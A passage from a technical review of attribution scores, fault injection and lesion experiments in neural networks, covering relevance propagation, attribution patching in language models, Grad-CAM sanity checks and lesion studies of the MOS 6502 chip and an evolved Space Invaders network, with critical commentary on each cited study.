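A neuron with a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contribute 6 and 4 passes relevances of 0.6 and 0.4 back to them. Every layer therefore has the same total relevance. The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 6 and −5 sum to 1, so the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −5. One variant, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the sum to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Another, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1 it doubles them, so 6 and −5 become 12 and −5, and the inputs receive about 1.71 and −0.71.

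In a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the gradient of the class score, apart from a scaling factor shared by all neurons. That product is also the first-order estimate of how far the class score would fall if the neuron were silent. Relevance therefore differs from the gradient mainly in taking the size of the activation into account.

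Schorn and colleagues report that, in their earlier 2018 study, relevance predicted which neurons are sensitive to errors better than gradients did. They explain that a gradient measures sensitivity to small disturbances, while relevance measures a neuron's whole contribution. This agrees with the formula, since a hardware error is rarely small and a plain gradient leaves out the size of the change.

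Schorn and colleagues' 2019 study uses relevance to compare whole layers, and the values it uses have little to do with what the neurons compute. If the total relevance of every layer is 1, a randomly chosen neuron in a layer of n neurons has an expected relevance of 1/n. They add up these values over all layers, with adjustments for pooling and for places where skip connections join. For example, they count a neuron's sensitivity four times if the next layer keeps only the largest of every four values, because errors that turn a low activation into a high one tend to pass through that step. The resulting index correlated strongly with the errors they measured by flipping bits. It can help an engineer choose between designs before training because it doesn't require trained weights, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect anything a layer has learned.

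Conductance follows the network from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. For a neuron with activation y, network output F, input values x_i and baseline values x′_i, it is

Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα,

with both gradients taken at the input x′ + α(x − x′). As α goes from 0 to 1, the image gradually appears and the neuron's activation changes. Conductance multiplies each small change in the activation by the gradient of the output at that moment and adds up the products. It is a form of integrated gradients, but the input moves, not just the neuron.

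The ReLU(a − 3) example shows what relevance and conductance can predict. Relevance starts with the actual output and assigns none of it to the constant −3. The baseline used for conductance gives a = 0.

| Score | Zeroing the activation at a = 5 (true drop 2) | Injecting 10,000 at a = 2 (true rise 9,997) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change | 5 | 0 |
| Relevance | 2 | 0 |
| Conductance | 2 | 0 |
| Gradients added up along the fault's own path | 2 | 9,997 |

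Relevance and conductance correctly predict the effect of the ablation in this simple case because the unit supplied the whole output. They fail to predict the effect of the injected value because they divide up an output the network has already produced, so a unit that contributed nothing to it gets a score of zero. They are therefore better suited to predicting the effects of ablations than of errors that create large new values.

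Relevance scores can also differ from the effect of an ablation when units are redundant. In the max(a, b) example, silencing either unit alone has no effect, but the scores must add up to the output of 1, so at least one unit gets credit.

### Using scores to choose where to inject

Experimenters can also use a score to guide injection toward sites where a fault is likely to matter. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) draws fault sites at random but makes high-scoring sites more likely. The probability of choosing a site depends on the neuron's conductance for faults in activations, and on gradients summed over several inputs for faults in weights. No site is excluded, so a long enough campaign can still reach all of them.

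They tested this on ResNet18 and VGG11, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of traffic signs. They ran every configuration for 24 hours with each of five random seeds, injecting roughly 10,000 faults per run. Their main measure was precision, the share of injected faults that lower the network's accuracy by at least a given amount.

Colucci and colleagues tested activation faults in the ResNet18 trained on traffic signs, with a threshold of 5% lost accuracy. When they used gradients to choose which bit to flip, choosing neurons by conductance rather than at random raised precision by 0.087. The gain was 0.121 when each bit was twice as likely to be flipped as the one below it. They put the measurement's standard deviation at about 0.05, so these gains are roughly two standard deviations. When the bit was chosen at random, precision stayed below 0.10 however they chose the neuron.

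The choice of bit thus mattered more than the choice of neuron or weight. For weights, Colucci and colleagues report their headline result of up to 15 times the precision of random sampling. That figure compares an informed choice of both weight and bit with a random choice of both, so it doesn't measure how well gradients identify important weights. The method worked less well on VGG11, where completely random sampling had higher precision than some of the more elaborate configurations.

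The gradient for a bit ranks faults well but gets their size wrong. It measures how fast the stored value changes when the bit is treated as a number that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. For a 32-bit activation of 0.5, the gradient at the highest exponent bit predicts that a flip will add about 44, but the flip actually adds about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The gradient still ranks that bit as the most dangerous, which is enough for choosing fault sites.

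In *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025) used relevance to decide which weights to protect. They calculated a relevance score for every weight in an AlexNet that classifies handwritten digits and a VGG16 that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Bit flips did the most damage in the weights with the highest relevance, less in the largest weights, and the least in random weights.

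They then stored three copies of the top 1% of weights and let a majority vote correct any copy that differed. AlexNet lost at most 2% of its accuracy when the weights were chosen by relevance, but its accuracy fell below 30% when the same number were chosen by size. In a separate comparison that allowed a loss of 5%, choosing weights by relevance needed 1% more memory in both AlexNet and VGG16. Choosing them by size needed 21% more in AlexNet and 16% more in VGG16, and tripling every weight needs 200% more.

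The algorithm published by Soroush and colleagues flips bit 29 of a 32-bit number. In the standard format, that divides any weight of ordinary size (below 2) by 2⁶⁴, which in practice sets it to zero. The faults were therefore ablations, which relevance should predict best, and the ranking might not hold for flips that make a weight enormous. The algorithm also injects faults only into the weights it has selected. If Soroush and colleagues tested the protection this way, the faults fell on the weights they had tripled, and the results are weak evidence about errors elsewhere in the network. They also didn't compare relevance with gradients, so the study can't confirm the earlier finding that relevance is the better predictor.

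### Attribution patching in language models

Language models have so many parts that testing each one is often impossible. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and activation patching needs a separate run for each. Attribution patching replaces those runs with the first-order estimate:

predicted effect = (activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient on this prompt.

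Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every part of the model at once. The researcher can then check the parts with the largest estimates by patching them. This check takes little compute and removes false alarms, so the serious errors are misses, which are parts with a large effect but a small estimate. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of misses.

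Gradients can greatly underestimate a patch's effect when attention is saturated. An attention head uses softmax to turn its scores for the earlier tokens into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two tokens and the first scores 10 points higher. Its weight is then 0.99995, which can hardly rise any further, so the gradient is only about 0.000045. If a patch makes the two scores equal, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.00045. The weight actually falls to 0.5, a drop more than a thousand times larger than predicted. Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads and positions takes less computation than two additional forward passes.

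The other cause is cancellation, which occurs when a component raises the output directly but lowers it through later components. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A gradient that overestimates the indirect effect by 10% puts it at −0.99, which leaves a total of 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of standing opposition behind self-repair, so such underestimates may be common in language models. The remedy is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and to average the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer that opposes the component reveals the direct effect.

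Kramár and colleagues examined the three largest misses among neurons that this remedy corrected. In two, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted how many forward passes each method took to find and confirm the most important components. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives, which included patching random groups of components and inferring individual effects from the results. The two corrections improved it further. The correction for cancellation helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because the near-perfect cancellation that hides a component usually occurs only on particular prompts. Attribution patching worked almost as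 well on two unrelated passages of text as on carefully matched prompts.

Even corrected scores can miss something important, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-scoring components. If a component has a large effect, the subsets that include it should give different results from those that don't. They then use a statistical test to find a probable upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

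### Adding the curvature

Including the second term of the formula also reduces the errors. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate this term for attention heads and other components in models with up to 9 billion parameters. A component usually has many activations, so δ becomes a list of changes, and ½hδ² becomes ½δᵀHδ, where H is a table of curvatures for every pair of activations. Storing H would take far too much memory, but a second backward pass gives Hδ directly.

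They found that the relevant curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function was 2 to 66 times smaller than that of the whole network and almost unrelated to it. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the full range of true effects. The correction can be applied once, or the change can be split into five steps with a new gradient and curvature at each:

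| Model and task | Gradient alone | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name task | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. The results for factual recall are harder to explain. Smaller steps and integrated gradients should both bring the estimate ever closer to the true effect, but with ten steps, integrated gradients still had an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the 40.7% for the other method. Curvature is unlikely to be the reason, because the two methods approximate the true effect in different ways and would probably not have such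 similar errors. The estimates and the "true" effects may have differed in some other respect, such as how the researchers set up the patch. Running both methods with many more steps would help to settle this.

In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by the gradient, which underestimated its effect 4.4-fold. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by gradient would have left it out of the circuit used to explain the model. Adding the curvature to the estimate moved the head up to 12th.

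Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. For this head it was 1.32, above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In a test on Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of its warnings were correct.

The amount of computation these methods need is a serious objection to them. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head and prompt for one correction step, and ten for five steps. Patching the head directly takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The warning score contains the same curvature term as the correction, so using it to decide which heads need correcting also takes a lot of computation. For a short list of doubtful heads, patching them directly is simpler and more accurate.

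### Multiplying weights by their gradients

The first-order estimate also works for weights. Setting a weight θ to zero changes it by −θ, so the predicted loss change is

−θ × ∂L/∂θ.

Researchers have long used versions of this quantity to decide which weights they can remove from a network. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, use it instead to look for the weights whose removal would harm a language model most.

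They removed weights from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B and tested the models on programming, arithmetic and common-sense questions. On most of the tests, Llama-3.2-3B scored close to zero after losing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, chosen by a score that combines gradient and value. Removing the same number of weights with the most extreme gradients, or the most extreme values, did much less harm. In one example, Qwen3-4B repeated the name "Greg" endlessly after losing 8,000 weights chosen by the combined score, but solved the problem correctly after losing as many chosen by gradient or by value alone.

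This supports the point that neither factor is enough by itself. But the results don't match the signs of the scores. Removing a weight should raise the loss if its score is positive and lower the loss if its score is negative. Datta and colleagues removed the highest-scoring weights in one test and the lowest-scoring in another, and the models collapsed in both. If the lowest scores were negative, as one would expect among billions of weights, the estimate wrongly predicted that removing those weights would lower the loss.

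Datta and colleagues prove that the score gives the change in loss when each weight changes by a small proportion. If a weight has a score of 2, for example, shrinking it by 1% raises the loss by about 0.02. This result doesn't cover removing 1,500 weights at once, because removal shrinks each weight by 100% and removing many together adds interactions that a sum of individual estimates can't include. The experiment shows that weights with extreme scores are sensitive, whichever way the gradient points, but it doesn't show that the score predicts the effect of removing them.

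The 1,500 weights are also unlikely to be the smallest set that disables the model. Subramanian and colleagues disabled the larger Llama-3-8B by removing three weights, and Qin and colleagues disabled Llama-3.2-3B itself by silencing four activations. Removing a few critical weights may cause most of the collapse, while removing many of the others may do no harm. Restoring the weights in small groups would show which removals cause the collapse. A ranking of single weights can also miss weights that compensate for each other, as those four activations do.

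Rounding is a fairer test of the theory, because it changes large weights only slightly. Datta and colleagues stored most weights in 4 bits and kept 5% or 10% of them in 16 bits, choosing which to keep by different scores. They then measured how many programming problems Llama-3.2-3B solved at the first attempt:

| How they chose the weights to keep in 16 bits | Problems solved, average |
|---|---|
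| At random | 29.2% |
| By size | 29.7% |
| By a curvature-based score | 34.8% |
| By weight × gradient | 35.2% |
| By both of the last two scores | 36.1% |

Choosing weights by size was hardly better than choosing them at random, while multiplying size by the gradient added more than five points. The difference between the size-times-gradient score and the curvature-based one was well within measurement uncertainty. In Gemma3-12B, all five averages lay between 52.3% and 53.6%, so the choice of weights made little difference.

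## Injecting a fault and redrawing the heat map

The change in loss shows how much a fault matters, but not which part of an image the corrupted unit was responding to. To investigate this, an experimenter can draw a heat map of the pixels that influenced the network's answer, inject a fault, and draw the map again. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this in the PyTorchFI paper, using a heat map computed from gradients.

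### From gradients to a picture

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build a heat map from the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps still record where things are in the image. They first choose a class, such as "dog", and calculate the gradient of its score y with respect to every activation A_k(i, j) in feature map k, where i is the row and j the column. The average gradient over the map's Z positions gives the map a weight:

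α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).

The heat at each position is the weighted sum of all the feature maps there, with negative values set to zero:

heat(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j)).

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their activations are 4 and 3, the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Where they are 1 and 6, the sum is −0.7, so the heat is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes.

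The Grad-CAM heat map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 positions in VGG. It can locate a cat, but it can't show that the network used the cat's stripes. Guided backpropagation gives finer detail. It carries the gradient of the class score back to the pixels and sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU. The resulting picture is sharp, but for a photograph of a cat and a dog, it is nearly identical for the two classes. Guided Grad-CAM combines the two methods by enlarging the coarse map to the size of the image and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the sharp one. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the product for "cat" shows the stripes and leaves out the dog.

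### One extreme value in DenseNet

Mahmoud and colleagues drew a Guided Grad-CAM heat map for one image that DenseNet, a convolutional classifier, had recognised correctly. They used gradients to estimate which feature maps had the least and most effect on the classification. When they wrote the value 10,000 into the one with the least effect, the heat map hardly changed and the top answer stayed the same. A fault in the one with the most effect skewed the heat map, but they don't give the value they injected or say whether the answer changed.

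They suggest that the experiment could grow into an iterative procedure for linking feature maps to regions of the image. They describe it in a single sentence, which amounts to these steps:

1. Draw the heat map and record the top answer without a fault.
2. Inject a fault into one feature map.
3. Draw the heat map again, and note how it and the top answer have changed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other feature maps.
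5. Use the changes to work out which regions the network relies on to reach the correct answer.

Nobody seems to have published results from this procedure. The outline doesn't specify how to measure a change in a heat map, which feature map to try next or how to combine the results. The closest published work may be *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), which perturbs the feature maps of intermediate layers to find those a network needs for its classification. It then visualises these maps with feature inversion, which looks for an image that would produce the same activations, so there is no shift between two heat maps to interpret.

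### How much of the result is built in

Mahmoud and colleagues call the experiment an early exploration, and one image can't support a general conclusion. A more serious problem is that the experiment uses gradients both to select the feature maps and to draw the heat map. If the fault is in the layer that Grad-CAM uses, raising one activation to 10,000 adds about 10,000 × α_k to the heat at that position. The heat rises by only 0.1 if α_k is 0.00001, but by 1,000 if α_k is 0.1, enough to exceed the heat everywhere else in the picture. Choosing a feature map by its gradient therefore largely determines how the heat map will change. This connection is weaker if the fault is in an earlier layer, but the paper doesn't name the layer.

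The unchanged top answer is more independent evidence, because gradients can badly underestimate the effect of a large fault, and the network might well have changed its answer when the value reached 10,000. In this one case, the gradient's prediction was right.

It is also unclear what a shift in the heat map would reveal about the feature map. The injected value, 10,000, does not depend on the image. If the experimenter injects it in the top left corner and α_k is positive, the Grad-CAM map lights up there, even if the feature map normally responds to ears in the middle of the picture. The procedure might then show only where the experimenter injected the faults.

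Silencing the whole feature map avoids this problem, because the regions that fade are the ones it had contributed to. In DenseNet's last layer, however, researchers can find these regions without injecting a fault. The network averages each final feature map over its area and computes the class scores from the averages in a single linear step, so the weights α_k don't depend on the activations. Silencing feature map k therefore only subtracts α_k A_k(i, j) from the sum at each position. Since researchers can plot that term directly, faults can add information only in earlier layers.

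A stronger version of the experiment would differ in several ways:

- It would use hundreds of images, and replace a feature map's activations with those it has on other images.
- It would choose feature maps by their measured fault effects, as Mahmoud and colleagues did in HarDNN, or at random.
- It would include controls, in which faults in randomly chosen feature maps change the class score by the same amount.
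- It would draw both heat maps for the same class. If a fault changes the top answer from "dog" to "cat", a map drawn for the new answer will look different simply because it explains a different class.
- It would draw the heat maps without gradients, for example by covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how far the class score falls.

With 196 patches, 1,000 feature maps and 100 images, covering patches would take about 20 million runs, compared with over 107 million for the bit-flip campaign in the same paper. The results would also give testable predictions. For example, if the heat maps suggest that a feature map responds to a dog's ears, covering the ears should lower its activations.

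### Corrupting the network to test the heat map

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues corrupted a network to test whether its heat maps depend on what it has learned. They worried that some heat maps look convincing only because they trace the outlines of objects. An edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

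"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. It also randomized single layers while the others kept their trained weights. The networks were Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, and small classifiers trained on either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

Adebayo and colleagues count plain gradients and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed as the network lost its learned weights. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Grad-CAM's result is less clear than a simple pass. Its maps for Inception-v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods by one of the measures used, structural similarity (SSIM).

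In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. The gradient and Grad-CAM heat maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit's strokes, although these networks had learned nothing general about digits.

Outlines can appear without any learning, as in a simple network that slides one random 3-by-3 filter over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. This pattern is constant in a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out in the gradient map whatever the filter's weights are.

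These results weaken half of the evidence from the PyTorchFI experiment, which used Guided Grad-CAM. If the heat map barely changes when every weight is random, an unchanged heat map after a single fault is poor evidence that the fault did little. The skewed heat map is harder to dismiss, since this kind of heat map rarely changes. But an extreme value can concentrate the coarse Grad-CAM map in one place, which would skew the final heat map even if the sharp picture it is multiplied by stayed the same.

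### What an unchanged heat map can mean

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that researchers read too much into these tests. They instead compared heat maps by whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's answer. In each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest heat-map scores, one after another, and recorded how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation clearly did better than plain gradients, almost the reverse of the ranking from randomized weights.

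They give two reasons for the reversal. One is that the similarity measure rewards noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two heat maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. Identical maps give 1. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so part of their success may come from that.

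The other reason is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behavior in place. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it either, so an accurate heat map should leave the grass blank before and after the randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues prove a theorem that applies to two equally large groups of activations. If one group is ten times as strong as the other and its total contribution to a neuron is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of matching that contribution.

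Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the relevance heat map barely changed. Most of the relevance had passed through the skip connection, which the fault didn't touch. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that ResNets tolerate random weights in most of their blocks. An accurate heat map should not change much after a fault that hardly affects the output.

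Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a heat map, but that researchers shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass. Their argument is convincing for partly randomized networks, but it doesn't defend guided backpropagation, whose heat map stayed nearly the same even when no learned weights remained.

Its success in the blurring test may also come simply from highlighting edges. Blurring mainly removes edges and fine texture, so a method that highlights edges will choose regions where blurring removes a lot, whether or not the method reflects anything the network has learned. Putting an ordinary edge detector through the same test would show how much of the success comes from this.

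The choice of images also matters, because in a photograph with one central object, an informative heat map and a drawing of the outlines highlight the same pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps in random ones, so both passed. Guided backpropagation seems to carry some information about what a network has learned, though single-object photographs can hide this.

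### Repairs and recent use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two fixes. To reduce the advantage of noisy methods, they average each heat map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing it with the original heat map. This narrowed the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. Noise that this averaging can remove therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

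Their other repair randomizes the whole network and measures how much the entropy of the heat map's values rises, rather than comparing pairs of pictures. It rests on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered map. None of the ten methods tested was consistently the best across four combinations of network and dataset, and none produced a map as disordered as a purely random one.

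Researchers still use the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image transformer, randomizing the deepest layers first, as Adebayo and colleagues did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to attribution methods, treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative.

Some recent studies take account of the criticism, including *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which cites it and uses the test only as an additional diagnostic. Maps from one relevance method, SplitLRP, still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a VGG16 were given random weights. Some similarity is expected because the convolutional layers were intact. But the three randomized layers turn image features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them can't show how the network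 tells one class from another.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) avoids the problem of surviving layers by randomizing every parameter. Its method selects pixels that are enough to preserve a network's output. On 100 ImageNet images, the regions selected for the trained and the random network had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.042. A method that selected pixels at random could also score this low, so a useful control would be to run the paper's method twice on the trained network and check that the selections agree.

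*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the weights of one layer at a time and compared each new heat map with the original. The correlation was about 0.1 for three layers but 0.92 for the fourth. The heat map may be insensitive to that layer, or the layer may hardly affect the output, in which case the map should barely change. Measuring how much the shuffling changes the output as well as the heat map would distinguish between these explanations.

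## Faults in systems whose workings are already known

Silencing one unit in a scene classifier made it worse at recognizing bedrooms and youth hostels, which suggests that the unit detects beds. The unit's weights came from training, so there is no design record to check this against. To test how reliable such inferences are, researchers have applied the same methods to systems they already understand, including a computer chip and transformers built or trained to run a known algorithm.

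### One transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor from 1975 that ran early home computers and video games. Engineers understand it completely, from single transistors up to the instructions it executes. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate its 3,510 switching transistors. They damaged one transistor per run and recorded whether the chip got far enough to draw the first frame of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall:

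| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

For about 5% of the transistors, a fault stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint, attributes the selective failures to operations that one program uses and another doesn't. For example, a fault that spoils only additions with a carry into the highest bit would stop only the games that make such an addition while starting up.

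Even a double dissociation, the kind of evidence neuropsychologists trust most, can mislead. If disabling one transistor stopped only Donkey Kong from starting, and disabling another stopped only Space Invaders, the two faults would form a double dissociation, although neither transistor is specialised for a game. These results would show only that the two games don't need exactly the same parts to start.

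The strength of a transistor's response was no better a guide to its role. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five they plotted is directly involved in setting the brightness.

The fault model also affects the counts. Jonas and Kording describe the transistors as removed, but their simulation forced each one permanently on. This has an effect only when the transistor would otherwise be off. A transistor that is normally on throughout start-up would therefore look unnecessary, even if the chip couldn't start without it. Forcing each transistor off as well would show how many of the 1,565 apparently harmless faults are harmless for this reason.

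### Too few behaviours, or the wrong unit?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains have far more redundancy than chips, and that a chip can run any number of programs, while in the brain "the software is the hardware".

His second point applies to artificial networks too. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor and were not damaged by the faults. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so damaging them is more like damaging the program. A commenter in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, suggested damaging the program in memory instead of the chip, and expected much better results because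 hackers have long studied programs this way. The commenter was guessing and had not yet read the paper, but the experiment would be easy to run.

A transistor may also be too small a unit. Several transistors make up a logic gate, and several gates make up a circuit that adds two bits, so a single fault usually breaks only a fragment of an operation. Jonas and Kording accept that damaging something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate the functions, but not that locating a function amounts to understanding it. Choosing larger units is also easy only when the modules are already known. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them.

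The small number of behaviours is probably the most serious limitation. Jonas and Kording acknowledge it, saying the faults would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Each of three games either starts or doesn't, which gives only eight possible patterns, so the experiment can't sort the transistors into more than eight groups. Twenty short test programs, each using one kind of instruction, would allow about a million patterns. Faults in the adder would then tend to stop the same programs, those that add. The 365 classes of a scene classifier are an advantage for the same reason.

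Jonas and Kording also doubt that the list of failures would generalize to a fourth game. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which takes up their question, proposes that reverse engineering should produce a faithful, short summary of the computation. A table with an entry for every transistor isn't short and doesn't describe the computation.

Better theories would also help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could search for one. Injecting faults is a good way to test such theories. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* uses simulated brain circuits with two areas, A and B, whose connections the researchers chose. In one circuit, B sends nothing back to A, so silencing B shouldn't change how many trials end in a "hit". In another, silencing B lowers the share of hits by 3 points. But in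 one type of network fitted to reproduce these circuits, silencing B turned every trial into a hit, which showed that the network's mechanism was wrong.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that researchers who test a method on a system they already understand may credit the method with an answer that came from their own knowledge. She prefers to test the methods on trained networks, which also resemble brains more than a chip does. A method would pass if it produced an explanation that new experiments confirmed.

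### A small network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network small enough to examine in full, with 19 neurons and 51 connections. They evolved it to play Space Invaders by varying the wiring and weights over many generations and keeping the networks that played best. The resulting network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human player.

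They first silenced one neuron at a time by cutting all its connections. Two of the input neurons, which they numbered −1 and −9, turned out to matter most, while silencing neuron 0 had almost no effect. They then cut one connection at a time. The most harmful cut was to a loop through which neuron 0 acts on itself, even though silencing the whole neuron had cut this loop too:

| What they cut | Effect on the score |
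|---|---|
| The loop from neuron 0 to itself | Largest drop for any single connection |
| The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 | No particular change |
| Both of these connections | Score restored |
| All 11 connections of neuron 0, including both of these | Almost none |

Neuron 0 is the output for "do nothing". Neuron −4 excites it, and the loop suppresses it so that other actions can be selected. Without the loop, neuron 0 is selected too often and the player freezes. Also cutting the connection from neuron −4 removes the excitation, and the network can play again. Fakhar and Hilgetag traced this mechanism in recordings of the damaged network. Neuroscientists call recovery after a second lesion the Sprague effect, which James Sprague first described in cats.

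This differs from redundancy, in which the joint fault does more harm than the single ones. It also reveals a weakness in subtracting the two single drops from the joint drop. If cutting the loop lowers performance by 1, and cutting the other connection or both lowers it by 0, the result is −1, the same as for min(a, b). But min(a, b) needs both units, while this network works with both connections missing. The three drops therefore need to be reported separately. The loop mainly cancels the harm that the other connection would do, so Fakhar and Hilgetag's statement that the two contribute much more together than separately could wrongly suggest that both are useful.

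Neuron 0 ranked first among the neurons by estimated Shapley value, and its loop ranked first among the connections. The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value because it does harm whenever the loop is missing. Cutting that connection alone had revealed no sign of this harm.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single faults give a biased picture and that Shapley values are more accurate. The claim of bias is convincing, at least for the two connections. Greater accuracy is harder to establish, because evolution produced the network and there is no independent record of how important each neuron is. A single fault measures what the intact network loses when one element is removed, while a Shapley value also counts what many damaged versions of the network would lose, so the two rankings can differ without either being wrong. The mechanism also doesn't explain why neuron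 0 ranks first, since silencing that neuron removes both the loop and the excitation that the loop counteracts.

The experiment does show that the size of the unit removed can reverse the conclusion. Someone would have ignored neuron 0 after silencing only whole neurons, or missed the source of the problem after cutting only single connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single faults to test specific hypotheses, not to map functions. A later study, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, including Kording, 2024), extended the use of joint faults to contributions that change over time. As its title indicates, a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution because later units transform that activity.

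### Transformers with a planted algorithm

If a transformer's algorithm is known, researchers can check the results of injected faults against it, which they could not do with the evolved network. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the program specifies what each attention head and MLP does. But unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and activations and use only a small part of their capacity, so a method could work on them and fail on a trained model.

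In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to carry out known programs, with each step assigned to a particular attention head or MLP. During training, they replaced the activation of one of these components with its activation on another input, made the same replacement in the program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs.

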